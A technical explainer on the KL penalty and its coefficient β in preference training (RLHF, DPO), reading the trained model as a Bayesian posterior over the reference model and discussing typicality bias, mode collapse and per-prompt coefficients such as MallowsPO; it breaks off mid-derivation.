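# What a Per-Example KL Coefficient Implies About the Prior an Aligned Model Keeps

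## The reference model, the KL penalty and preference training

In preference training, developers adjust a language model toward responses that people prefer. Most methods also penalise the model for drifting away from a fixed starting point, the reference model, and a multiplier written β sets the size of that penalty. Developers have usually picked one β for a whole training run. Some newer methods give each training example its own β, so that the model can move far from the reference on one prompt and hardly at all on another. The implications of a varying β for the reference depend on the mathematics of the single-β case.

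### From text prediction to preference pairs

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It gives every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these probabilities. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses the model as a policy, a rule that gives every response y a probability π(y|x) given a prompt x.

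Pretraining sets the probabilities by next-token prediction on a very large body of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is a poor assistant. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then goes on to a deadline in an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses, and it learns the form of an answer. This fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

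Imitation alone does not determine which of the possible answers a model should give. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that a developer may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half the population holds without repeating it in half of its answers. Developers can use preference data to specify which answers they want. A labeller reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ form a preference pair. Comparisons suit people better than scores do, since Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained ratings. But comparisons are still noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues each picked the best of four responses, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing.

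### Log-odds, KL divergence and the Bradley–Terry model

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and only two responses are possible. Response A attributes the color to the scattering of sunlight, and response B attributes it to the reflection of the sea. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4.

The log-odds of A over B are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, here ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If training raises A to 0.9, the log-odds become ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The change, 1.79, is the log-ratio margin Δ:

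$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution has moved, where Δ compares only two responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

In the example this is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23 nats, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Identical distributions have a KL divergence of zero. Real models have far too many possible responses to compute the sum, so training programs sample responses from the model and average the difference between their log-probabilities under the model and under the reference.

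Swapping the two distributions in the example changes the KL to 0.31 nats. Preference training normally uses the order in the formula, often called the reverse KL, which averages over the responses that the trained model produces. It heavily penalises producing responses that were improbable under the reference, but only fairly lightly penalises no longer producing responses that were probable under it. If training drove B to zero, the reverse KL would be only 0.51 nats, while the swapped version would be infinite. In the experiments of *ARMOR* (2026), a method for stabilising reinforcement learning, a larger β cut the reverse KL drastically but did much less to limit the KL in the other direction.

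The last ingredient links preferences to numbers. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a reward r(x, y), and that the log-odds of a person preferring one response equal the difference between the two rewards:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, people prefer A with probability σ(1) = 0.73. Rewards of 7 and 6 give the same probability. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between rewards within a prompt, not their absolute level. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the original form of preference training, developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs by choosing the rewards that make the recorded preferences most probable.

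### The penalised objective and its optimum

Given a reward, training looks for the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

A higher β keeps the trained model closer to the reference. (Some papers put the multiplier on the reward instead, so a reader has to invert their values to compare them.) With β = 1 and a reward of 1 for A and 0 otherwise, the example model scores 0.60 if its probability of A stays at 0.6. Moving all probability to A earns a reward of 1 but incurs a KL penalty of 0.51, for a total of 0.49. The best policy gives A a probability between 0.6 and 1.

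Finding it takes a few lines of algebra. Write the KL term as an average over the model's own responses, so that the objective becomes the average of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Divide by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Then define a normalising constant for each prompt,

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

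and add and subtract its logarithm. What remains is the KL divergence between π and another distribution, minus log Z(x), and log Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

In the example, A has weight 0.6e = 1.63 and B has weight 0.4. Their sum, Z, is 2.03, so A ends with probability 0.80 and the score is 0.71. With β = 5 the optimum gives A only 0.65, and with β = 0.1 it gives A more than 0.9999. Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 for a similar reason, to keep its scale consistent across training.

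### Deriving the DPO loss

RLHF reaches for this optimum by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the model. Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter route, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs directly. Their derivation runs the formula for the optimum backwards. Take logarithms of both sides and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\Big[\log Z(x)+\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]$$

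At first sight this is no help, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Subtract the expression for $y_l$ from the expression for $y_w$:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last two terms cancel, and they cancel for two reasons. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the same Z(x) appears twice. Both also carry the same β, so the same multiplier stands in front of it each time. What is left is βΔ. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, replace the unknown optimum π* with the model in training, and ask for the model that makes the recorded preferences most probable. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

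$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]$$

The loss no longer contains a KL term. β now multiplies the margin Δ, and it restrains the model by setting how large the margin must be before a pair counts as learned. Training starts with the model equal to the reference, so Δ is 0 and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69 for any β. Each pair then pushes the model to raise the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$ with a force proportional to β·σ(−βΔ), and the factor σ(−βΔ) shrinks as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, the implied preference probability σ(βΔ) reaches 73% only when Δ reaches 10 nats. With β = 5, it reaches 73% at 0.2 nats, so the push fades after the model has moved much less from the reference.

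### What a single β was meant to do

The KL penalty is older than preference training. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) traces it to KL-control, which Todorov and Kappen developed around 2010. Jaques and colleagues applied it to sequence models in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues then used it for learning from human comparisons.

The main worry in that setting was that the reward model is an estimate fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and strong optimisation steers the policy towards responses where the estimate is wrong. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recount a controlled study by Gao and colleagues in which the learned reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while a stronger "gold" reward peaked and then fell. Staying near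 the reference keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was fitted on.

The KL penalty, weighted by β, does more than guard against errors in the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues also used it to keep the model's output varied and as part of how they defined their story-continuation tasks. Labellers judged only the style of a passage in those tasks, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. Rafailov and colleagues likewise mention preserving diversity and keeping the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. A single coefficient therefore controls how strongly training guards against reward-model errors, preserves variety and relies on the reference model's command of English, and the formula doesn't separate these purposes.

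Choosing the number was awkward too. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference. For some experiments they therefore fixed the distance and let β follow:

$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the relative gap between the measured KL and the target, clipped to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. β rises by at most 2% per update if the model has drifted too far from the reference model, and falls by at most 2% if it has stayed too close. The target was 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description, both on 24-token continuations. The summarisation runs used a fixed β instead, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The controller changes β over time, but at any given moment β is the same for every prompt and response.

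### Values in recent recipes

Published values of β for DPO span more than two orders of magnitude, though much of the spread comes from differences in how log-probabilities are combined over a response. Standard DPO sums them over all the tokens. Using that sum, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched β from 0.03 to 0.3 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and OLMo-7B-SFT, and from 0.01 to 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Recipes in the OLMo family of open models use β = 5, including those in *Olmo 3* (2025) and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which post-trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

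These recipes use a length-normalised loss, so a β fifty times larger does not make them fifty times more conservative. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this loss as dividing each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. A length-normalised β of 5 is therefore equivalent to 0.1 on the summed scale for a 50-token response and 0.01 for a 500-token one. So a recipe with a single published β already applies different coefficients to long and short responses. Sometimes the two responses in a pair get different coefficients, and then Z(x) no longer cancels exactly.

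Many current models are also trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to, say, a mathematics problem. The KL coefficient at this stage tends to be small. The OLMo 2 run in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* used 0.01, but rewards were rescaled within each group of responses, so this value is not comparable with a β used with a raw reward. Early RLHF subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, whereas reasoning recipes often add it to the loss as a separate term, according to *ARMOR*, to avoid penalising long responses.

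Several reasoning recipes drop the KL penalty altogether. *Olmo 3* uses no KL loss in its reinforcement learning stage, and *MiMo* (2025) reported that removing the term released more of the model's potential without making training unstable. Lambert gives two reasons for dropping it. Reasoning runs have grown longer, so keeping the model close to its starting point is a greater drawback, and a program that checks answers is harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model. The second reason fits the history above, since distrust of the reward was the main motive for the penalty.

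The practice is not universal. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, used a KL coefficient of 0.04. Without the penalty, it collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, and its errors rose as training went on. But the penalty tied the model to a recent snapshot of itself, because the experiments trained from scratch and had no reference model to keep. The result is evidence that a KL term can steady training, but it gives little evidence about the value of what a reference model contains.

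All of these choices either fix β for a run or adjust it for the run as a whole. Yet the case for staying near the reference differs between prompts. The reference may be reliable on the colour of the sky but poor at declining a dangerous request, and one label may reflect careful judgement while another is a guess. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets β separately for each training instance. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues for a Bayesian reading. On that reading, the reference model is a prior and β determines how much weight the preferences get relative to it. If β changes from one example to the next, does the trained model still keep a single prior? And does a high β on a given example represent trust in the reference or doubt about the label?

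## The trained model as a Bayesian posterior

In Bayesian inference, a prior gives the probability of each hypothesis before some evidence arrives, and a likelihood gives the probability of that evidence under each hypothesis. The posterior is proportional to the product of the two. The optimum of preference training, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is more than a resemblance and explains why the KL penalty belongs in the objective.

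### Turning a reward into evidence

Without the KL penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best response, or splits it among responses that tie for best. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. Better exploration or a perfect reward wouldn't prevent it, because any probability on a worse response lowers the expected reward.

To bring in the reference, they define a yes-or-no variable O whose probability, given a response, is exp(r). If r is the log-probability that a passage is inoffensive, for instance, then exp(r) is the probability that it is inoffensive. The reward must never exceed zero for this to work, but one can subtract a constant from any bounded reward without changing the optimum. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of responses conditional on O = 1:

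$$\pi(y\,|\,O=1)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y))}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,\exp(r(y'))}$$

This is the optimum for β = 1. For other values, the derivation absorbs β into the reward, so the likelihood becomes exp(r/β).

Variational inference is the standard way around a sum too large to compute, like the one in the denominator: choose a distribution that is easy to work with and move it as close as possible to the posterior. Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on the log-probability of O = 1, for any policy π:

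$$\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}\;\;\ge\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The right-hand side is the penalised objective with β = 1, and the gap is the KL divergence from π to the posterior, as in the earlier derivation of the optimum. Raising the objective therefore brings the policy closer to the posterior. On this account, the penalty is the term that makes the problem one of inference, rather than an extra safeguard added to reward maximisation.

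The Bayesian view separates choosing a target distribution from getting a real model to match it. Korbak and colleagues call these steps modelling and inference. A trained model can go wrong because the target was wrong or because training didn't reach it. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, accordingly says that RLHF conditions on preferences only "in the limit", and treats it as a stronger claim that models trained in practice are conditional models.

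Korbak and colleagues list several limitations of the Bayesian view. It offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters, most obviously β. Annotators in two studies they cite agreed with one another just 68% and 72% of the time, which makes it doubtful that there is one true reward to condition on. They also leave unexplained Bai and colleagues' finding that, during RLHF training, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

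A short calculation partly addresses that last point. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The posterior with coefficient β then has an average reward s²/β above the reference's and a KL divergence of s²/(2β²). The gain in reward is therefore s√(2·KL), so the posteriors for different values of β follow the square-root rule. It is still an open question why a single run at a fixed β should pass through these posteriors during training.

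The Bayesian reading also requires a KL penalty. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out that training aims at a reward-tilted version of the reference model only when the KL term is on, which excludes many recent reasoning recipes.

### How many times the evidence counts

Dividing the posterior probability of one response by that of another removes the normalising constant. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

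The coefficient β divides the reward difference and leaves the reference's log-odds unchanged. In the posterior, the exponent on the prior is therefore one at every β, and the evidence counts 1/β times. Lowering β, which is commonly described as weakening the prior, instead gives the evidence more weight.

Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 10% and response B 90%, while annotators prefer A 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3. The prior odds of A are 1 to 9, and the evidence multiplies them by 3^(1/β). At β = 1 the factor is 3, so A ends at 25%. At β = 0.5 the factor is 9, and A ends at 50%. At β = 0.1 it is 59,049, and A ends at 99.98%. At β = 5 it is only about 1.25, and A ends at about 12%.

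Filtering gives the same numbers. If we draw responses from the reference, keep every A and discard two out of every three Bs, A makes up 25% of what remains. A second pass through the same filter raises A's share to half, and after ten passes almost all the remaining responses are A.

A Bayesian statistician would run the filter twice only if the evidence had arrived twice. In preference training, the developer decides how many times the reward difference counts by choosing β, regardless of the number of labels. A thousand annotators who split 75 to 25 imply the same reward difference as a million who split the same way, although the larger group estimates it more precisely. Counting the difference "once" at β = 1 has a clear meaning only because Bradley–Terry rewards are in units of log-odds, and if the reward were on an arbitrary scale, the count would be arbitrary too.

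The reference model also keeps its exponent of one through successive stages of training. The thesis describes alignment as a continual process in which the posterior from one stage is the prior for the next. If a first stage uses reward r₁ with coefficient β₁, a second uses r₂ with β₂, and both reach their optimum, the resulting policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_1/\beta_1+r_2/\beta_2)$. The scaled rewards, which serve as the evidence, add inside the exponential and leave the exponent on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ unchanged.

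### Responses with equal reward

If two responses have the same reward, the second term in the log-odds formula is zero, so the posterior keeps the reference's odds between them. For example, if response A is split into two wordings with equal reward, and the reference gives them 8% and 2%, their odds are 4 to 1 both before training and in the posterior, whatever the value of β. At β = 0.1, where B has almost no probability left, the two wordings have probabilities of about 80% and 20%.

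A very low β overrides the reference model's preferences only between responses with different rewards. Among responses with equal rewards, the trained model keeps the reference's ranking, including any part of it that a developer would rather remove. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applies this to mathematics problems, where every correct answer typically earns a reward of 1. If the reference strongly favours one solution method, lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but never makes a rare correct method more likely relative to a common one.

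For the same reason, varying β across prompts does not change these odds. Each prompt has its own posterior, in which equally rewarded responses keep their reference odds. A prompt's β affects only how far a difference in reward can move the odds between responses away from the reference.

### Separating trust from overcounting

If the prior always enters in full, it is not obvious what it means to trust the reference more or less. Rearranging the posterior helps. A geometric pool combines two distributions by raising each to a power and multiplying the results, with powers that add up to one. On the log-odds scale this is a weighted average of two opinions. The posterior is such a pool, raised to a further power:

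$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\Big[\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\;\beta/(1+\beta)}\;\cdot\;\exp(r)^{\,1/(1+\beta)}\;\Big]^{(1+\beta)/\beta}$$

Multiplying out the exponents returns 1 for the reference and 1/β for exp(r), as before. The weight β/(1+β) is the reference's share of the trust, which runs from zero to one as β rises. The outer exponent sharpens the pooled distribution by pushing probabilities away from an even split. For the 10% example, the two steps look like this:

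| β | Reference's share | A after pooling | Sharpening exponent | A in the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 16% | 1.2 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 37% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 50% | 3 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 69% | 11 | 99.98% |

Pooling alone keeps the probability of A between the reference's 10% and the annotators' 75%. At β = 0.1, it gives nearly all the weight to the annotators, which raises the probability from 10% to 69%. Sharpening then raises it to 99.98%, far above either source's probability.

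Some sharpening is legitimate. At β = 1 the exponent is 2, which follows from Bayes' rule, because two independent sources that both favour a response justify more confidence together than either does alone. Below β = 1, training counts the same labels more than once. Because β controls both trust and sharpness, a developer who lowers it to give annotators a larger share of the trust also makes the model more certain of whatever the pool favours.

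### When annotators favour typical text

Even at β = 1, the argument for sharpening assumes that the two sources are independent. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give a reason to doubt this. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and a pretrained model gives familiar text a high probability. An annotator with that tendency partly repeats the reference's own opinion. The researchers write the reward as

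$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\,\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+\epsilon(x)$$

where α measures the bias toward typical text and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt and so cancels. Substituting this into the posterior gives

$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;\exp\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The exponent on the prior is no longer one. The reference counts once in its own right and another α/β times through the labels.

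In the running example, the reference favours B by ln 9 in log-odds. If α = 0.5, typicality bias lowers the annotators' preference for A by half of that, or ln 3. Their observed preference for A is ln 3, so without the bias it would have been ln 9, and they would have preferred A 90% of the time. At β = 1, the trained model would then have produced A 50% of the time instead of 25%.

With biased labels, the two equally good wordings with reference odds of 4 to 1 end at 8 to 1 when β = 1, and at 4,096 to 1 when β = 0.1. Lowering β therefore makes the model produce the wording that was more likely under the reference almost every time, even though a lower β weakens the penalty for departing from the reference.

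*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It uses 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tests whether the more typical response, meaning the one a base model gave higher probability, also received the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α are 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of receiving the higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates of α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

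These values need converting before they go into the exponent, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Inserting 0.57 directly at β = 0.1 would give an exponent of 6.7. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the equivalent α is 0.0057 and the exponent is 1.06. (With a length-normalised loss and β = 5, both quantities are already per token, and the exponent is about 1.11.) An exponent of 1.06 can still matter, because long responses often differ by tens of nats under the reference. At a difference of 50 nats, it multiplies the odds by about 17 compared with an exponent of 1.

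It is also unclear how much of α is bias. Responses matched on correctness can still differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing may be both more probable under a base model and more helpful to a reader. In a supplementary test, five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs across four preference datasets, but this would also happen if base models had learned something about quality. The sign of α seems well supported, but its size is much less well supported as a measure of error.

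Collecting more labels would not remove the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias, because the bias is in the preferences themselves. Changing the prompt does recover some of the lost variety. In the *Verbalized Sampling* demonstration, a model gave the same joke five times when asked directly for a joke about coffee, but gave five different jokes when asked for five with their probabilities. In creative writing tasks, such prompts increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Much of the reference model's range evidently survives training, even where direct requests no longer produce it.

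### Mode collapse at low β

The coffee joke is an example of mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few responses when many would do. When β is low, the posterior predicts mode collapse even if the labels are unbiased and training works perfectly. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally probable under the reference model and whose rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a common setting in reinforcement learning, the higher-reward response becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

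By the same analysis, two responses are equally probable in the posterior when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the opposing difference in their reference log-probabilities. In the 10% example, that is ln 3/ln 9 = 0.5. In a simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues gave the less probable of two good regions a reward of 1.0 and the more probable one 0.75. They predicted that the policy's preference would switch at β = 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. For any such pair, both responses keep substantial probability only within a narrow range of β, and the location of that range varies from pair to pair.

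Yet *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, by showing that if the reference gives every response some probability, so does the optimum. The proof is correct and compatible with the other result, because a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ still has some probability. The disagreement is over the definition of collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a model avoids collapse only if all high-reward responses have high probability. This definition is more useful to anyone who samples from the model.

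Their experiment with a language model is harder to interpret. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Equal rewards should have preserved the reference model's odds, so unless those odds were already extreme, training overshot the posterior. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) describe a possible mechanism in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. The gradient of expected reward multiplies each outcome's update by its current probability, so early differences in probability grow.

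GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation. It picks one good response as an anchor and adjusts the reward of every other good response y by β times the difference between the anchor's reference log-probability and that of y. In the notation of the previous section, this sets α to −β among good responses and reduces the prior's exponent there to zero. In the number task, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On creative questions, Qwen3-1.7B trained with this method and the usual reverse KL gave 4.14 distinct kinds of answer on average, against 3.88 with the unmodified algorithm, a difference within the margin of error. The method produces variety by removing the influence of the reference's probabilities on the choice among good responses. That suits random numbers, but it would be a loss wherever those probabilities reflected differences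 in quality that the reward left out.

A model can also collapse without overcounting. In self-distillation, a copy of the model that has seen a correct answer acts as a teacher for the model itself. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) derives the optimum of this procedure with a KL penalty. The optimum is a geometric pool of teacher and reference, with weights 1/(1+β) and β/(1+β) and no sharpening exponent. It can still narrow the model because the teacher shares the reference's biases and favours answers that resemble the common ones. As with typicality bias, the evidence partly repeats the prior. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, self-distillation collapsed to one region at every β, while ordinary reinforcement learning kept both at every β above zero.

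### Separate weights for variety and fidelity

The pooling identity suggests giving trust and sharpness separate controls, and Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, do so. They start by splitting the KL divergence into two parts. One is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model produces text that the reference finds improbable. The other, with a minus sign, is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability widely. An ordinary KL penalty gives both parts the weight β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, keeps β for the cross-entropy and gives the entropy its own weight. (They call it α, but η avoids confusion with typicality bias.) The optimum becomes

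$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\;\beta/\eta}\;\exp(r/\eta)$$

Setting η = β restores the standard posterior. With η = 1 the evidence counts once, and with η = 1 + β the result is the geometric pool with no sharpening. In the 10% example at β = 0.1, the probability of A is 99.98% with η = β, 71% with η = 1, and 69% with η = 1 + β.

Slocum and colleagues care about the difference because annotators often disagree for good reasons. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses that the reference finds equally probable, standard training at β = 0.1 produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. They attribute this to the KL penalty, but the cause seems to be the small value of β. The penalty contains the only term in the objective that rewards variety, and a small β leaves that term too weak. Without the penalty, the model would produce the majority's choice every time.

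The experiments used Mistral-7B models with β fixed at 0.1. On chat data, the ratio η/β was raised from 1 to 11, ending at η = 1.1, which gives exactly the unsharpened pool. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than the usual higher-temperature sampling, which flattens each token's distribution separately. It also helped on hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. On the hardest grade-school problems, it needed 84 samples to match standard DPO's results with 128. On easy and medium problems, standard DPO did best.

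Quality was best at intermediate values of η and declined as η approached its upper end. Slocum and colleagues suggest noisy labels are one reason. Annotators of their chat dataset disagreed 37% of the time, much of it probably by accident, and overcounting then works like a majority vote that filters out mistakes. Another likely reason is that, in the formula, raising η flattens the reference along with the evidence. At η/β = 11, the prior's exponent is only 1/11, so the reference's strong preference for fluent over garbled text shrinks by the same factor as its preference for one opinion over another.

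## Trust in the reference model or doubt about the labels

Because only the ratio r/β enters the posterior, doubling β(x) on a prompt x has the same effect on the policy as halving every reward for that prompt. In the running example, where β = 1 raises response A from 10% to 25%, either change would raise A to only 16%, so no one can tell from the trained model which change the developer made.

Preference data might seem to settle the matter, because the Bradley–Terry model puts rewards in units of log-odds. But it does so by assuming that annotators are equally consistent on every prompt. Drop that assumption, and let c(x) measure how reliably a difference in reward shows up in the labels:

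$$p(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(c(x)\,[\,r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\,]\big)$$

When the reward difference is 1, annotators pick the better response 73% of the time if c(x) = 1, 88% if c(x) = 2 and 62% if c(x) = 0.5. From the labels, we can estimate only the product of c(x) and the reward difference. More labels make that estimate more precise but don't let us separate the two factors.

### Two readings of one loss

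Suppose a developer trains with DPO and gives each prompt its own coefficient b(x), so that the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(b(x)\,\Delta\big)$$

Under the trust reading, annotators are equally consistent on all prompts, so c(x) = 1 and b(x) is the KL coefficient β(x). Under the noise reading, the KL coefficient is β₀ for all prompts and annotators' consistency varies, so c(x) = b(x)/β₀. DPO's expression for the reward difference is β₀Δ, and multiplying it by c(x) gives b(x)Δ, as in the trust reading.

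The loss, its gradients and the trained model are the same whether per-example KL coefficients express trust in the reference model or doubt about the labels, so any evidence for one reading over the other has to come from outside the loss. If the coefficients express trust in the reference model, a developer should reset them when a better reference model becomes available, but not when more careful annotators relabel the data. If they express doubt about the labels, the reverse is true.

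If we read the coefficient as a measure of label noise, a high b(x) means consistent labels. If annotators are consistent and still only 75% of them prefer A, then A must be only slightly better, and the model needs to move only a little. If annotators are careless and 75% of them prefer A anyway, A must be much better. In the running example with β₀ = 1, A ends at 16% if c = 2, at 25% if c = 1 and at 50% if c = 0.5. So a high coefficient inside the DPO loss can express trust in the reference or confidence in the labels, while doubt about the labels corresponds to a low coefficient.

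### MallowsPO

In *MallowsPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) derived a prompt-dependent coefficient from noise in the preference labels. They point out that people agree on what 1 + 1 is but not on the best American city to live in, and that standard DPO treats the two questions alike.

Their starting point is a model of rankings that Mallows introduced in 1957. It assumes a central ranking μ₀ of the n possible responses, and gives any other ranking μ a probability that falls with its distance from μ₀:

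$$P(\mu)\;\propto\;\phi^{\,\sum_y(\mu(y)-\mu_0(y))^2},\qquad 0<\phi\le 1$$

Here μ(y) is the position of response y, and φ is the dispersion. As φ approaches 0, everyone gives the central ranking, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely. With three responses and φ = 0.5, the central ranking has a probability of 65%, each ranking that swaps two neighbours has 16%, and the complete reversal has 0.25%.

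To connect rankings to preference pairs, suppose that people compare every pair of responses independently and prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(γ[μ₀(y₂) − μ₀(y₁)]). This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward −μ₀(y) and consistency γ. Now keep only the sets of comparisons that fit together into a ranking μ. A response in position μ(y) wins n − μ(y) comparisons, and each win contributes a factor exp(−γμ₀(y)). The denominators are the same for every ranking, so

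$$P(\mu)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\gamma\sum_y (n-\mu(y))\,\mu_0(y)\Big)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\gamma\sum_y \mu(y)\mu_0(y)\Big)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_y(\mu(y)-\mu_0(y))^2\Big)$$

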